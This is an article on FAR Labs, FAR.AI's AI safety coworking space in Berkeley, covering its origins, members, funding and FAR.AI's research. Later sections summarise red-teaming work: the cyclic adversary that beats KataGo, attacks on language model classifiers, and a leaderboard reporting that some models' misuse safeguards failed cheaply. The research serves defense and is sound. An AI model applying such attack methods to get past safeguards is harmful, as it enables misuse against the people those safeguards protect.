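# FAR Labs: FAR.AI's AI safety coworking space in Berkeley

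## Berkeley's shared safety office before FAR Labs, 2021 to March 2023

FAR Labs is a shared office in downtown Berkeley, California, for people and organizations working on AI safety. The research nonprofit FAR.AI opened it in March 2023. That month, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, closed an older shared office in Berkeley where FAR.AI had been a tenant.

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work is alignment research, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Many AI safety researchers work at universities and AI companies. Others work at nonprofits with a handful of staff, or alone on a grant, and a shared office gives them the desks, meeting rooms and colleagues that a large employer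 would provide. Some are newcomers who come through MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a program that pairs them with experienced mentors.

### The Fund for Alignment Research

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR. *What's New at FAR.AI*, an account of the organization's first year and a half, dates its start to July 2022, when it launched publicly, but the name is older. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) recommended $425,800 for the Fund so that the researcher Ethan Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. That grant apparently dates from October 2021, since Open Philanthropy described a later grant of $463,693 for Perez's projects as following support from that month.

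FAR.AI now lists two co-founders, Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* (2022), named four leaders: Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. Perez had just finished a PhD and the other three were still working on theirs. The announcement does not mention Berzins. Josh Jacobson was interim chief operating officer in 2022 and early 2023, according to his FAR.AI staff page, *Josh Jacobson*. Berzins held the post by the end of 2023. His own page, *Karl Berzins*, lists an earlier job as acting operations chief of an Australian robotics company. None of these sources says when Berzins joined FAR.AI.

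The founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution to hire them through, while capable people who wanted to enter the field had no entry-level jobs open to them. FAR would recruit and train a technical team and lend it to researchers, at first free of charge. The founders contrasted this with BERI, an older Berkeley nonprofit that handled operations for research groups and mostly hired people at their request. FAR.AI later said it chose research that was too large for one academic or independent researcher and not in the interest of for-profit companies.

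In mid-2022, FAR had six full-time-equivalent staff and an office in Berkeley, and was hiring the first member of its operations team, according to the job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022). It could offer only a contractor's position because it was still a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that held its money and its legal status. FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022, according to its *Financials and Transparency*. That December it received $625,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. When Lightcone announced the closure in January 2023, FAR.AI had been a legal entity for about three months and had recent funding that was not tied to a single project.

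### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened its shared office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival, including AI) and for two overlapping communities, the rationalists around LessWrong and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace (2023) estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office in total, counting guests and party-goers. Lightcone later estimated that a little over 100 people had more or less permanent access. Three organizations had their main office there: FAR.AI; AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop; and Encultured, a start-up. MATS participants also worked there, typically for two and a half months.

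Habryka and Pace published the running costs, which add up as follows.

| Item | Per month | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Lightcone staff time | (given per year) | $75,000 |
| Total | | $1,395,000 |

That is roughly $14,000 a year for each of 100 regular users. Some readers of the announcement calculated $2.22 million a year because they mistakenly counted the $75,000 of staff time as a monthly cost. The table omits furniture and a second floor that Lightcone rented for five or six months, which raised the rent to about $140,000 a month. When a reader estimated a total of about $2.1 million for a year and a half, someone from Lightcone replied that the true figure was closer to $3 million.

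The office was expensive partly because Lightcone set it up in a hurry. Lightcone did not yet know whether anyone wanted an office, so it started in a WeWork, a commercial coworking building, where it could get one running in three weeks. It stayed for about a year while it looked for a permanent home. Habryka and Pace estimated that they had paid one and a half times what they needed to, which implies that an ordinary lease of one to two years would have saved about $23,000 a month. Lightcone mostly did not pass the cost on to users, and it came to regret that. A team member later argued in a comment for charging whenever possible, because free space had made relations between host and guests "weird and sycophantic".

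### Habryka's doubts about the community

Lightcone originally planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought and was renovating. On January 26, 2023, Pace told users on the office's internal chat that Lightcone would close the office instead of moving it, and that the last day would be Friday, March 24.

Habryka, who led Lightcone, thought the office had helped the people in it but worried that this might be bad. Such an office helps its users do more of whatever they already do, so its value depended on the surrounding community being "roughly on track", and Habryka no longer trusted that it was. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 contributed heavily to this distrust. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's largest donors, and Lightcone had taken money from FTX's charitable fund that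 year. Habryka saw the fraud as extreme in scale but not far out of character for the community, which Habryka thought too often excused deception for the sake of good ends.

The doubts began before FTX collapsed. Habryka had written the longest list of them in October 2022, and most of the items concern AI. People worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have sped up the race they feared. One of their best-known techniques, training a model on human ratings of its answers, had made chatbots easier to sell and had probably attracted investment. Much alignment research looked to Habryka suspiciously like ordinary work on making AI more capable.

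A few of the complaints were about the office itself. Habryka feared it had reinforced a social hierarchy in the Bay Area, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Several researchers had also said they thought better away from Berkeley, though Habryka was not sure the evidence supported this.

Habryka hedged all of this heavily. He admitted to feeling alienated as a familiar scene became professional, and noted that people in that position tend to invent grand reasons for preferring the old days. He concluded only that the chance of the office doing harm was high enough that Lightcone could no longer justify the money and effort.

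### Pace's case against offices

Pace shared much of this gloom and wrote at length about careerism among newcomers, but also objected to running an office at all. Pace thought that understanding how a space was working took at least a fifth of one's week there, and ideally half, and Lightcone had two sites while the hotel was under renovation. Pace also thought it was hard to experiment with a different culture or mix of people in an office, because once Lightcone had promised people desks, its job was mostly to supply them and keep out of the way. Pace cited MATS as an example of misdirected effort, since Lightcone had supported many participants for two and a half months each when a four-day workshop might have shown which few to invest in further.

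The most important complaint for any successor is that the office produced few new collaborations. Pace saw some, including a series of mathematics talks and teamwork among researchers on one alignment approach, but thought that new joint projects came mainly from people who already had a long history together. This was one organizer's impression, but Pace had spent a lot of time in the building and had just interviewed 16 of its users. Pace wanted to replace the office with something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven, the event campus that Lightcone made out of the hotel, turned out to be close to that.

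These two sets of reasons apply differently to a new office. A host that works in the only building it runs would not have Pace's trouble with two sites. Habryka's argument, if it is right, counts against any office that helps the same community grow, whoever runs it. New collaborations were scarce, and another host might do better at this but would have to show it.

### The replies

Readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum disputed Lightcone's reasoning more than its decision. One did not see what OpenAI's founding years earlier had to do with an office in 2023, and remembered people in the building as strongly opposed to speeding up AI. Lightcone answered that the office had led people to take jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its resources would keep flowing to such companies one way or another. Another reader asked why Lightcone did not just admit better people. Lightcone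 replied that the office was meant to serve the whole effective altruism community, and that it could not decide alone who belonged to that community.

Others thought Habryka had been unfair to the field in writing that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were really trying to make the subject look respectable. One commenter estimated the share at 10 to 20 percent. A DeepMind safety researcher agreed that some of the lab's work, especially their own, had that purpose and defended it as worthwhile, but called it "pretty wild" to describe all of DeepMind's safety work that way. When pressed on how much the community had sped up the arrival of advanced AI, Habryka gave only about a 3 percent chance that it had done so by more than a decade.

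The best evidence for the office came from people who had used it. A former MATS participant wrote that they learned the field more than three times as fast around other alignment researchers as they did without them. This is one grateful user's self-estimate, and it reflects the benefit of having colleagues nearby, which another building could also provide. Another commenter, estimating the loss from the closure, assumed that a typical resident would be about a third less productive without the office. Nobody in the discussion had measured either effect, so people had to use their own judgment to weigh Habryka's fear against the users' gratitude.

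### Eight weeks to move

The tenants had 57 days between the announcement and the last day. They also had some warning, because in the weeks before the announcement Pace had interviewed the leaders of all three organizations and 13 individual users, for about 45 minutes each. Pace concluded that the date would not disrupt any MATS mentorships and that it gave the organizations a comfortable amount of time to make new plans. Anyone who wanted to stay in the building could rent a room directly from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. Pace also opened a chat channel where people could propose what to do next.

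One commenter believed that the organizations in the office had raised money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. The commenter wondered what the closure would change if their work continued elsewhere. Another, who had worked in the office almost from the start, said they had recently advised someone who might set up a new space for alignment research. Neither commenter named FAR.AI.

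FAR.AI did not present its new space as a successor to the Lightcone Offices either, and neither *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023) nor *What's New at FAR.AI* mentions them. The idea that FAR Labs replaced the older office is therefore an inference from the dates and the tenants. The Lightcone Offices closed in the month FAR Labs opened, and by the end of 2023 FAR.AI, AI Impacts and MATS, all of which had used the Lightcone Offices, were working from FAR Labs. The inference is strong up to a point, since FAR.AI had to find desks somewhere, but it had only about a dozen staff even at the end of 2023 and could have rented a few rooms for itself instead of opening a shared space.

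## The opening and first members of FAR Labs, March 2023 to 2024

In its newsletter for January to March 2023, AI Impacts (2023) wrote that it had recently moved to an office it shared with FAR.AI and "other partner organizations". It thanked FAR.AI's team for organizing the space and Lightcone for hosting AI Impacts over the previous year and a half. So of the three organizations that had their main office with Lightcone, at least FAR.AI and AI Impacts moved more or less directly from the Lightcone Offices to FAR.AI's new space. FAR.AI's 2023 accounts of the space do not mention the third, Encultured.

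The evidence points to FAR Labs opening in March 2023, except for a history page on FAR.AI's website that puts its founding in the third quarter of that year. FAR.AI gave March as the opening month when it announced the space in October, adding that it had spent the past six months setting it up, and repeated the date in December. AI Impacts, a separate organization, had already moved in when it wrote its newsletter for the first quarter, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant for FAR Labs in March. The later date may refer to the end of the setup period, when FAR.AI was preparing to take applications, but that is a guess.

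### What FAR.AI offered, and to whom

Ben Goldhaber publicly announced FAR Labs on October 2, 2023, according to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *FAR AI* page. FAR.AI's tax filing for 2024 lists him as director of FAR Labs. At the time of the announcement, the space had about 30 members, whom FAR.AI had apparently found without an open call. FAR.AI now invited applications from anyone who qualified.

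FAR.AI wanted FAR Labs to be, "first and foremost", a place to do great work. It provided private offices, dedicated desks, shared desks, catering and a gym so that people working on hard problems would have fewer distractions. It also wanted a "warm, intellectually generative culture", saying that interesting and fun conversations are among the best parts of sharing an office. Finally, it wanted to support collaboration among members and with other alignment organizations, academics and industry researchers.

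Ben Pace thought the Lightcone Offices had produced few new collaborations. FAR.AI may have hoped that talks and shared meals would lead to more, but neither the October announcement nor the December overview mentions a project that members of different organizations started together at FAR Labs. It was perhaps too early to expect one, since the space had been open for only nine months.

Applicants had to be actively working on AI safety or something close to it. FAR.AI counted technical and governance work, and gave field building (bringing new people and institutions into AI safety), advocacy and fundraising as examples of related work. People who did no research could therefore qualify. FAR.AI also said it wanted the space to welcome many viewpoints, but it did not say how it would choose among applicants who met the requirement.

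FAR.AI said it preferred organizations to individuals. In October it hoped to add one to three organizations focused on alignment and "perhaps a handful" of independent researchers, for a total of 40 to 50 members. Pace, by contrast, had imagined keeping at most a small office, for independent researchers. FAR.AI gave no reason for its preference. One practical advantage is that a single agreement with an organization can fill several desks, and an organization is less likely to leave when one person's grant runs out.

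### Who moved in

By December 1, 2023, two months after the announcement, FAR Labs had about 40 members, the bottom of its target range (*What's New at FAR.AI*). FAR.AI counted four anchor organizations in both October and December, so the ten or so members added in between probably came from growth at those organizations or from individuals and small teams. However, FAR.AI reused much of the October wording in December and may not have updated the number of organizations. It later reported 40 to 50 members for 2024.

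FAR.AI did not list the four anchor organizations. Its December overview names only FAR.AI itself, AI Impacts and MATS as residents. That leaves one anchor unidentified if FAR.AI counted itself among the four, and two if it did not. AI Impacts also left the "other partner organizations" unnamed in its newsletter. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had sent a speaker to the seminar at FAR Labs by December, but so had Oxford University, and sending a speaker is not evidence that an organization worked from the space.

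The independent researchers are equally hard to identify, because FAR.AI mentioned "several" in December but named none of them. It is also unclear how many of the first 40 members were FAR.AI's own employees. If most of its dozen staff worked in Berkeley and FAR.AI counted them as members, they made up a good part of the total.

### The MATS scholars of spring 2024

The most detailed outside account of people working at FAR Labs in this period is MATS's retrospective on a program extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. The main program lasts ten weeks, which is often too short to finish a paper. The extension gives some participants, whom MATS calls scholars, about four more months to complete their research and plan their next job. Fifty scholars applied for the 2024 extension, and MATS accepted 36.

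Four of the 36 scholars (11%) were based at FAR Labs. About 16 worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, and about 16 worked remotely. MATS said that some remote scholars get access to coworking spaces such as FAR Labs, so a few more than four may have used it.

Four is a small number for an organization that was itself a resident of FAR Labs, and immigration rules partly explain it. According to MATS, people from abroad can generally do independent research in Britain for up to six months, but the United States typically limits their visits to three months at a time, which is shorter than the extension. London was also the traditional center of the extension, and some mentors lived in time zones closer to Britain's. Even scholars already in the United States tended to prefer working remotely to being in the Berkeley office, and gave MATS no reason beyond personal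 preference. This is mild evidence that researchers don't badly need such an office, though after ten weeks with a cohort, these scholars may have wanted some quiet, or may have had homes and families elsewhere.

MATS wrote that scholars based at the two offices used them "frequently and consistently". It published a breakdown only for London, where 58 percent worked from the office regularly, 25 percent less often and 17 percent hardly ever, despite having signed up. If attendance at FAR Labs was similar, "frequently and consistently" slightly overstates it. Scholars in Berkeley could also attend talks and events at FAR Labs and meet people there.

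The retrospective cannot show whether working at FAR Labs improved anyone's research. MATS reported that about 75 percent of scholars published their results in some form, but it did not break the figure down by office, and the four people in Berkeley were too few for a meaningful comparison. Sixteen scholars, most of them from London, answered its survey at the end of the extension.

### Seminars, talks and the training plan

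By December 2023 FAR Labs had a weekly FAR Seminar, with speakers from FAR.AI, AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities and Oxford, among others. Two of those four were residents, so the seminar was partly a way for members to learn what their neighbors were working on. *What's New at FAR.AI* also lists lightning talks (very short presentations), lunch talks, workshops and happy hours. The seminar continued through 2024, when FAR.AI described the speakers as researchers and founders presenting their work to the community.

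In October 2023, FAR.AI said that in 2024 the FAR Labs team would begin offering programs to build research and operations skills, for members and for others in AI safety. It especially wanted to identify good practices and train members to build and expand effective teams. This fit FAR.AI's original purpose of training staff for other researchers. By December, it described the goal of the space itself similarly, as helping young organizations and research agendas get started and grow faster.

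There is little evidence that the training took place. FAR.AI's tax filing for 2024 mentions the seminars and a "team-in-residence program" meant to support new organizations in the field, but no courses or training. The residency was probably the closest to the original plan, since it also aimed to help organizations get started, but the filing does not list the teams that took part or what they received besides a place to work. MATS wrote that FAR Labs offered workshops and seminars in spring and summer 2024, and some of these may have taught skills. The filing had room for only a few sentences on each program, so FAR.AI could have run some training and left it out. If it did start a regular course for managers or researchers, it did not publicize it much.

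### Dues and grants

FAR.AI planned to cover the office's daily costs with members' dues and to pay for programs, outside visitors and workshops with grants. In October 2023 it said that FAR Labs ran "at cost/a slight loss" and that it aimed to have members cover the full cost of the office. The Lightcone Offices, by contrast, had been mostly free to use. According to its *Programs* page, FAR.AI now offers free visits of up to four weeks and still prices longer memberships to cover operating costs.

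Outside money was there from the beginning, though. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for FAR Labs, which it described as an office space for people working on AI safety and alignment. The grant fits one commenter's belief that the departing tenants had turned to the same funders as Lightcone, since Lightcone had named Open Philanthropy among its own main funders in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*

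A much larger grant of $1.7 million over three years followed in April 2024. It is listed in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $1.8 million for FAR.AI's events and outreach, so the FAR Labs grant did not have to cover the large workshops that FAR.AI held elsewhere.

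Spread evenly, the second FAR Labs grant comes to about $567,000 a year, or $14,200 for each of 40 members. If the first grant had to last the 13 months until the second, it came to about $258,000 a year. On that assumption, Open Philanthropy's yearly support roughly doubled six months after FAR.AI said it hoped the office would become fully member-supported. Some of the increase may have paid for the new programs, which FAR.AI had always meant to fund with grants.

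By coincidence, $14,200 is almost exactly what the Lightcone Offices cost per regular user, according to Lightcone's published budget. But Lightcone's figure is a running cost, regardless of who paid it, while the FAR Labs figure is only one funder's subsidy. That subsidy excludes whatever members paid in dues and any money FAR.AI may have added, so a fair comparison needs the full cost of FAR Labs.

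FAR.AI reported something close to that in its Form 990 for 2024, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities. FAR.AI's website links to its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Siviq, a website that republishes data from such returns, FAR.AI spent $1,142,509 in 2024 on its "research hub and coworking space", including the seminars and the residency. That was about 15 percent of its spending on programs. The next table compares that cost with the grant and with FAR.AI's earned revenue, which is the most that dues are likely to have brought in.

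| | Per year | Per member, if 40 | Per member, if 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the space and its programs, 2024 | $1,142,509 | $28,600 | $22,900 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant, spread over three years | $566,667 | $14,200 | $11,300 |
| All of FAR.AI's earned revenue, 2024 | $429,091 | $10,700 | $8,600 |

On these figures, FAR Labs cost considerably more per person than the Lightcone Offices, partly because the two hosts counted costs differently. Lightcone counted only $75,000 a year of staff time and left out some other costs. At FAR Labs, Goldhaber's pay and benefits alone came to $160,701 in 2024, and FAR.AI presumably charged most of that to the space. Lightcone's staff also served many more people, some of whom may have come in less often than a typical FAR Labs member. FAR Labs' rent seems to have been lower. FAR.AI spent $517,275 on premises of all kinds in 2024, or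 about $43,000 a month, while Lightcone paid $70,000 a month for its main space.

FAR.AI's filings do not list dues separately. FAR.AI reported program income of $339,412 in 2023 and $429,091 in 2024, and labeled the 2024 sum only as "earned revenue". That sum could include consulting fees, because FAR.AI also tested AI companies' models for weaknesses in 2024 and its policy is to charge for such work. There is weak evidence that a large part of the program income was dues. On the return's line for gifts, grants, contributions and membership fees, the 2023 entry exactly equals FAR.AI's contributions plus its program income, so whoever prepared the return may have regarded the program income as membership fees. However, the 2024 entry is $200,000 higher than the same sum for that year.

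Dues covered at most 38 percent of what FAR.AI spent on the space and its programs in 2024, assuming all earned revenue came from members. This is consistent with the "slight loss" of October 2023, which referred to the daily costs of the office in its first months. Some of the 2024 gap may be the cost of FAR.AI's own desks rather than a subsidy to outsiders, because FAR.AI also worked from the space and an organization does not record dues from itself as income.

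Still, members' dues did not yet cover the full cost of the office. FAR.AI's premises alone cost more than all its earned revenue. It could cover the difference because it received $23.3 million in contributions that year, though most of that was for other work.

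## FAR.AI's robustness research and Alignment Workshops, 2022 to 2026

FAR.AI is better known for its research on adversarial robustness and its Alignment Workshops than for its office. Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. At the workshops, machine learning researchers discuss AI safety. FAR.AI's best-known result, about the board game Go, slightly predates the office.

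### Beating KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture any stones they completely enclose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They chose it partly because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was far better than any human and had learned by playing against itself, which should reveal mistakes an opponent could punish.

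The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

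The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. This won 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which found a deeper flaw. This "cyclic" adversary places a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A much weaker human player could have seen the danger and saved the stones.

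KataGo plays better when it examines more positions, counted in "visits", before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the cyclic adversary. It still lost 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

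The adversary was nonetheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. In a month on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary's losses to amateurs are the best evidence that it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by being a stronger player. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

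The result is a clear counterexample to the hope that AI systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and their adversary could train indefinitely against a fixed opponent. However, KataGo was not the only program with the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that almost never lose to humans.

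The paper first appeared in November 2022, and by mid-December KataGo's developers were training the program against the cyclic attack. FAR Labs opened in March 2023, so it cannot have contributed to the attack's discovery.

### Trying to defend Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI researchers and collaborators tested three defenses. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defense that stops only earlier attacks is of little use.

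| Defense | Wins for a newly trained cyclic adversary | Visits per move by the defended program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developers had devised the practice positions themselves. They started a small share of its training games in the middle of a cyclic attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary but still lost to new versions of the same attack. At 512 visits, it also lost 91 percent of games to an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

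The nine rounds of attack and defense did somewhat better. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The adversary from the last round took more computing power to train, 26 percent of the defended program's, and held up better against deep search.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program had trouble judging large rings because its convolutional network reads the board in small patches. To test this, the researchers built a program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players, but the ring attack still beat it. That makes the usual training method, in which a program plays only itself, a more likely cause of the weakness.

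All three defenses made attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack was easy. But the programs did not generalize from one ring to the next the way a human beginner does after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues thought that training on a much wider range of attacks might still work. They also argued that open-ended uses of AI will probably be even harder to defend than Go, which has few legal moves and a clear winner. This is plausible, but a company that runs an AI system can change its defenses during an attack, which the Go programs could not do.

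### Does size make language models robust?

Nikolaus Howe started FAR.AI's project on language models in June 2023, three months after FAR Labs opened. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In most of the tests, a model sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

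Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

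Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of the two sides. For a given model, the computing power *A* that an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate grew roughly as

*A* = *c* × *D*^*s*

where *D* is the computing power spent on adversarial training and *c* and *s* are constants. In the spam test, *s* was below 1 for every model size. If the defender doubled its spending, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. But the whole curve shifted in the defender's favor as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it.

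This is more hopeful than the Go results, but it assumes a trend will continue well beyond the models studied. The experiments also tested only one kind of defense, while AI companies use several at once.

### A 2026 comparison of leading models

FAR.AI now tests such combined defenses. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

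Some companies can now make their models hard to misuse, which Adam Gleave had not expected. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, introduces Gleave as having been fairly pessimistic about defenses until recently. Gleave is still cautious. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Gleave told the workshop that FAR.AI's testers now rarely get through all the defenses on leading companies' models, but often find that every layer except one has failed. A single new technique could then defeat the whole system. KataGo is a reason to take this risk seriously, because it could beat every known version of the cyclic attack until someone trained a new one.

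### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI lists eight Alignment Workshops in *Past Events*. Its event pages give no attendance for Vienna or Santa Cruz.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Conference nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 27–28, 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | |
| December 10–11, 2023 | New Orleans | about 140 | NeurIPS |
| July 21, 2024 | Vienna | unknown | ICML |
| October 24–25, 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | unknown | |
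| April 23, 2025 | Singapore | over 150 | ICLR |
| December 1–2, 2025 | San Diego | over 300 | NeurIPS |
| March 2–3, 2026 | London | over 200 | |
| July 6, 2026 | Seoul | nearly 200 | ICML |

Researchers from AI companies and universities organized the San Francisco pilot, and FAR.AI may have had little to do with it. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, FAR.AI counted two workshops in 2023 with about 150 participants in total. The New Orleans workshop alone had about 140, so the total can't include the pilot's 80.

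The New Orleans workshop was meant to tell machine learning researchers about AI safety and help them find research topics and collaborators. FAR Labs has a different audience, since its members must already work on safety or something close to it. Workshops have been held next to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which are large machine learning conferences, so that they can reach researchers who have already made the trip.

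In January 2026 FAR.AI said it would expand from two Alignment Workshops a year to three. It had held two by July, and in November its *Events* page listed only policy conferences, in Brussels and Washington in early 2027. It is hard to tell how much the workshops have achieved. The *Past Events* page quotes the computer scientist Brad Knox calling the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he had attended, but does not report how many participants later took up safety research.

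FAR.AI has also run more specialized meetings. In 2023, it helped organize the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on a joint statement about AI risks. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop in San Francisco. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could verify claims about an AI system without full access to it.

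### What the office contributes

The clearest link between FAR Labs and the rest of FAR.AI is the staff. FAR.AI's employees work from the space, and in December 2023 a single operations team of three supported the researchers, ran the office and organized the events. Members of other organizations can hear about FAR.AI's research at the weekly seminar, which FAR.AI also streams.

The workshops have little connection to the FAR Labs building. None of the eight Alignment Workshops took place in Berkeley. *Past Events* lists two specialized meetings there, one in April 2024 on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees and one in April 2026 on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards), but does not name the venues. The 2026 meeting had 200 participants, four times FAR Labs' reported peak membership in 2024, so it probably met somewhere larger. Size does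 not explain every choice of location, since FAR.AI also held a February 2026 workshop on AI deception in San Francisco, for only about 25 people.

There is no documented case of members of different organizations at FAR Labs starting a paper or project together. FAR.AI did much of the work on its two 2024 robustness papers after the office opened. The papers list affiliations with FAR.AI, MIT, the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, but not with AI Impacts or MATS, the two other known residents of 2023. FAR.AI evidently found its main collaborators through academic ties that did not depend on a shared office.

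The office may still have had an effect, since papers list authors' employers rather than where they sat, and a useful conversation rarely makes anyone an author. Howe and colleagues, for example, thank Daniel Ziegler for a conversation that helped focus an earlier version of their scaling paper, but do not say where it took place. Two people from MATS also led a discussion at the AViD workshop, though FAR.AI could easily have met them outside the office. Pace's complaint that a shared office produced few new collaborations may or may not apply to FAR Labs, but nothing published so far refutes it.

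### A small part of a growing organization

Open Philanthropy, FAR.AI's main funder, paid for the office, the events and the research with separate grants. Its page *FAR AI — AI Field Building* confirms the 2024 grants for events and for FAR Labs. The other figures below come from three pages on Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's grant database: *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* and *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*.

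| Purpose | Date | Amount | Length | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAR Labs | April 2024 | $1,700,000 | 3 years | $567,000 |
| Events and outreach | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | 2 years | $900,000 |
| General support | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | $720,000 |
| Events and outreach | 2025 | $6,650,000 | 2 years | $3,325,000 |
| Research, fellowships and governance | September 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | $9,558,000 |

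If FAR.AI spends each grant evenly over time, FAR Labs received about 26 percent of the yearly money from the three grants of April 2024. Its share fell to about 4 percent once the 2025 grants had started and the older events grant had run out. These shares are approximate, partly because the funder changed the amount of the general support grant in July 2025. They also exclude $12 million that the funder recommended in June 2024 for FAR.AI to pass on to other safety researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. That grant may account for about half of the $23.3 million in contributions that FAR.AI reported for 2024.

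FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), reports over $30 million in commitments from all funders in 2025. This roughly agrees with the copied figures, in which the two grants from that year total $35.3 million. The announcement names four funders besides Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but based on these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money.

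FAR.AI had five technical staff at the end of 2023. In January 2026 it announced plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows annually and hold more events. It did not list FAR Labs as an area of expansion, but called the office "a hub for AI safety innovation" and said the new funding would help it too. The announcement does not say where the new researchers and fellows would work. If most of them came to Berkeley, they could take up much of the office's space.

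## FAR Labs among Berkeley's safety offices, 2025 to December 2026

FAR Labs still offers roughly what it did in 2023. According to *Programs*, members get adjustable desks with 4K monitors, wired internet, and daily catered lunch and dinner. They can book rooms ranging from a one-person call booth to an event space for 50. Visits of up to four weeks are free, but the page lists no price for longer memberships.

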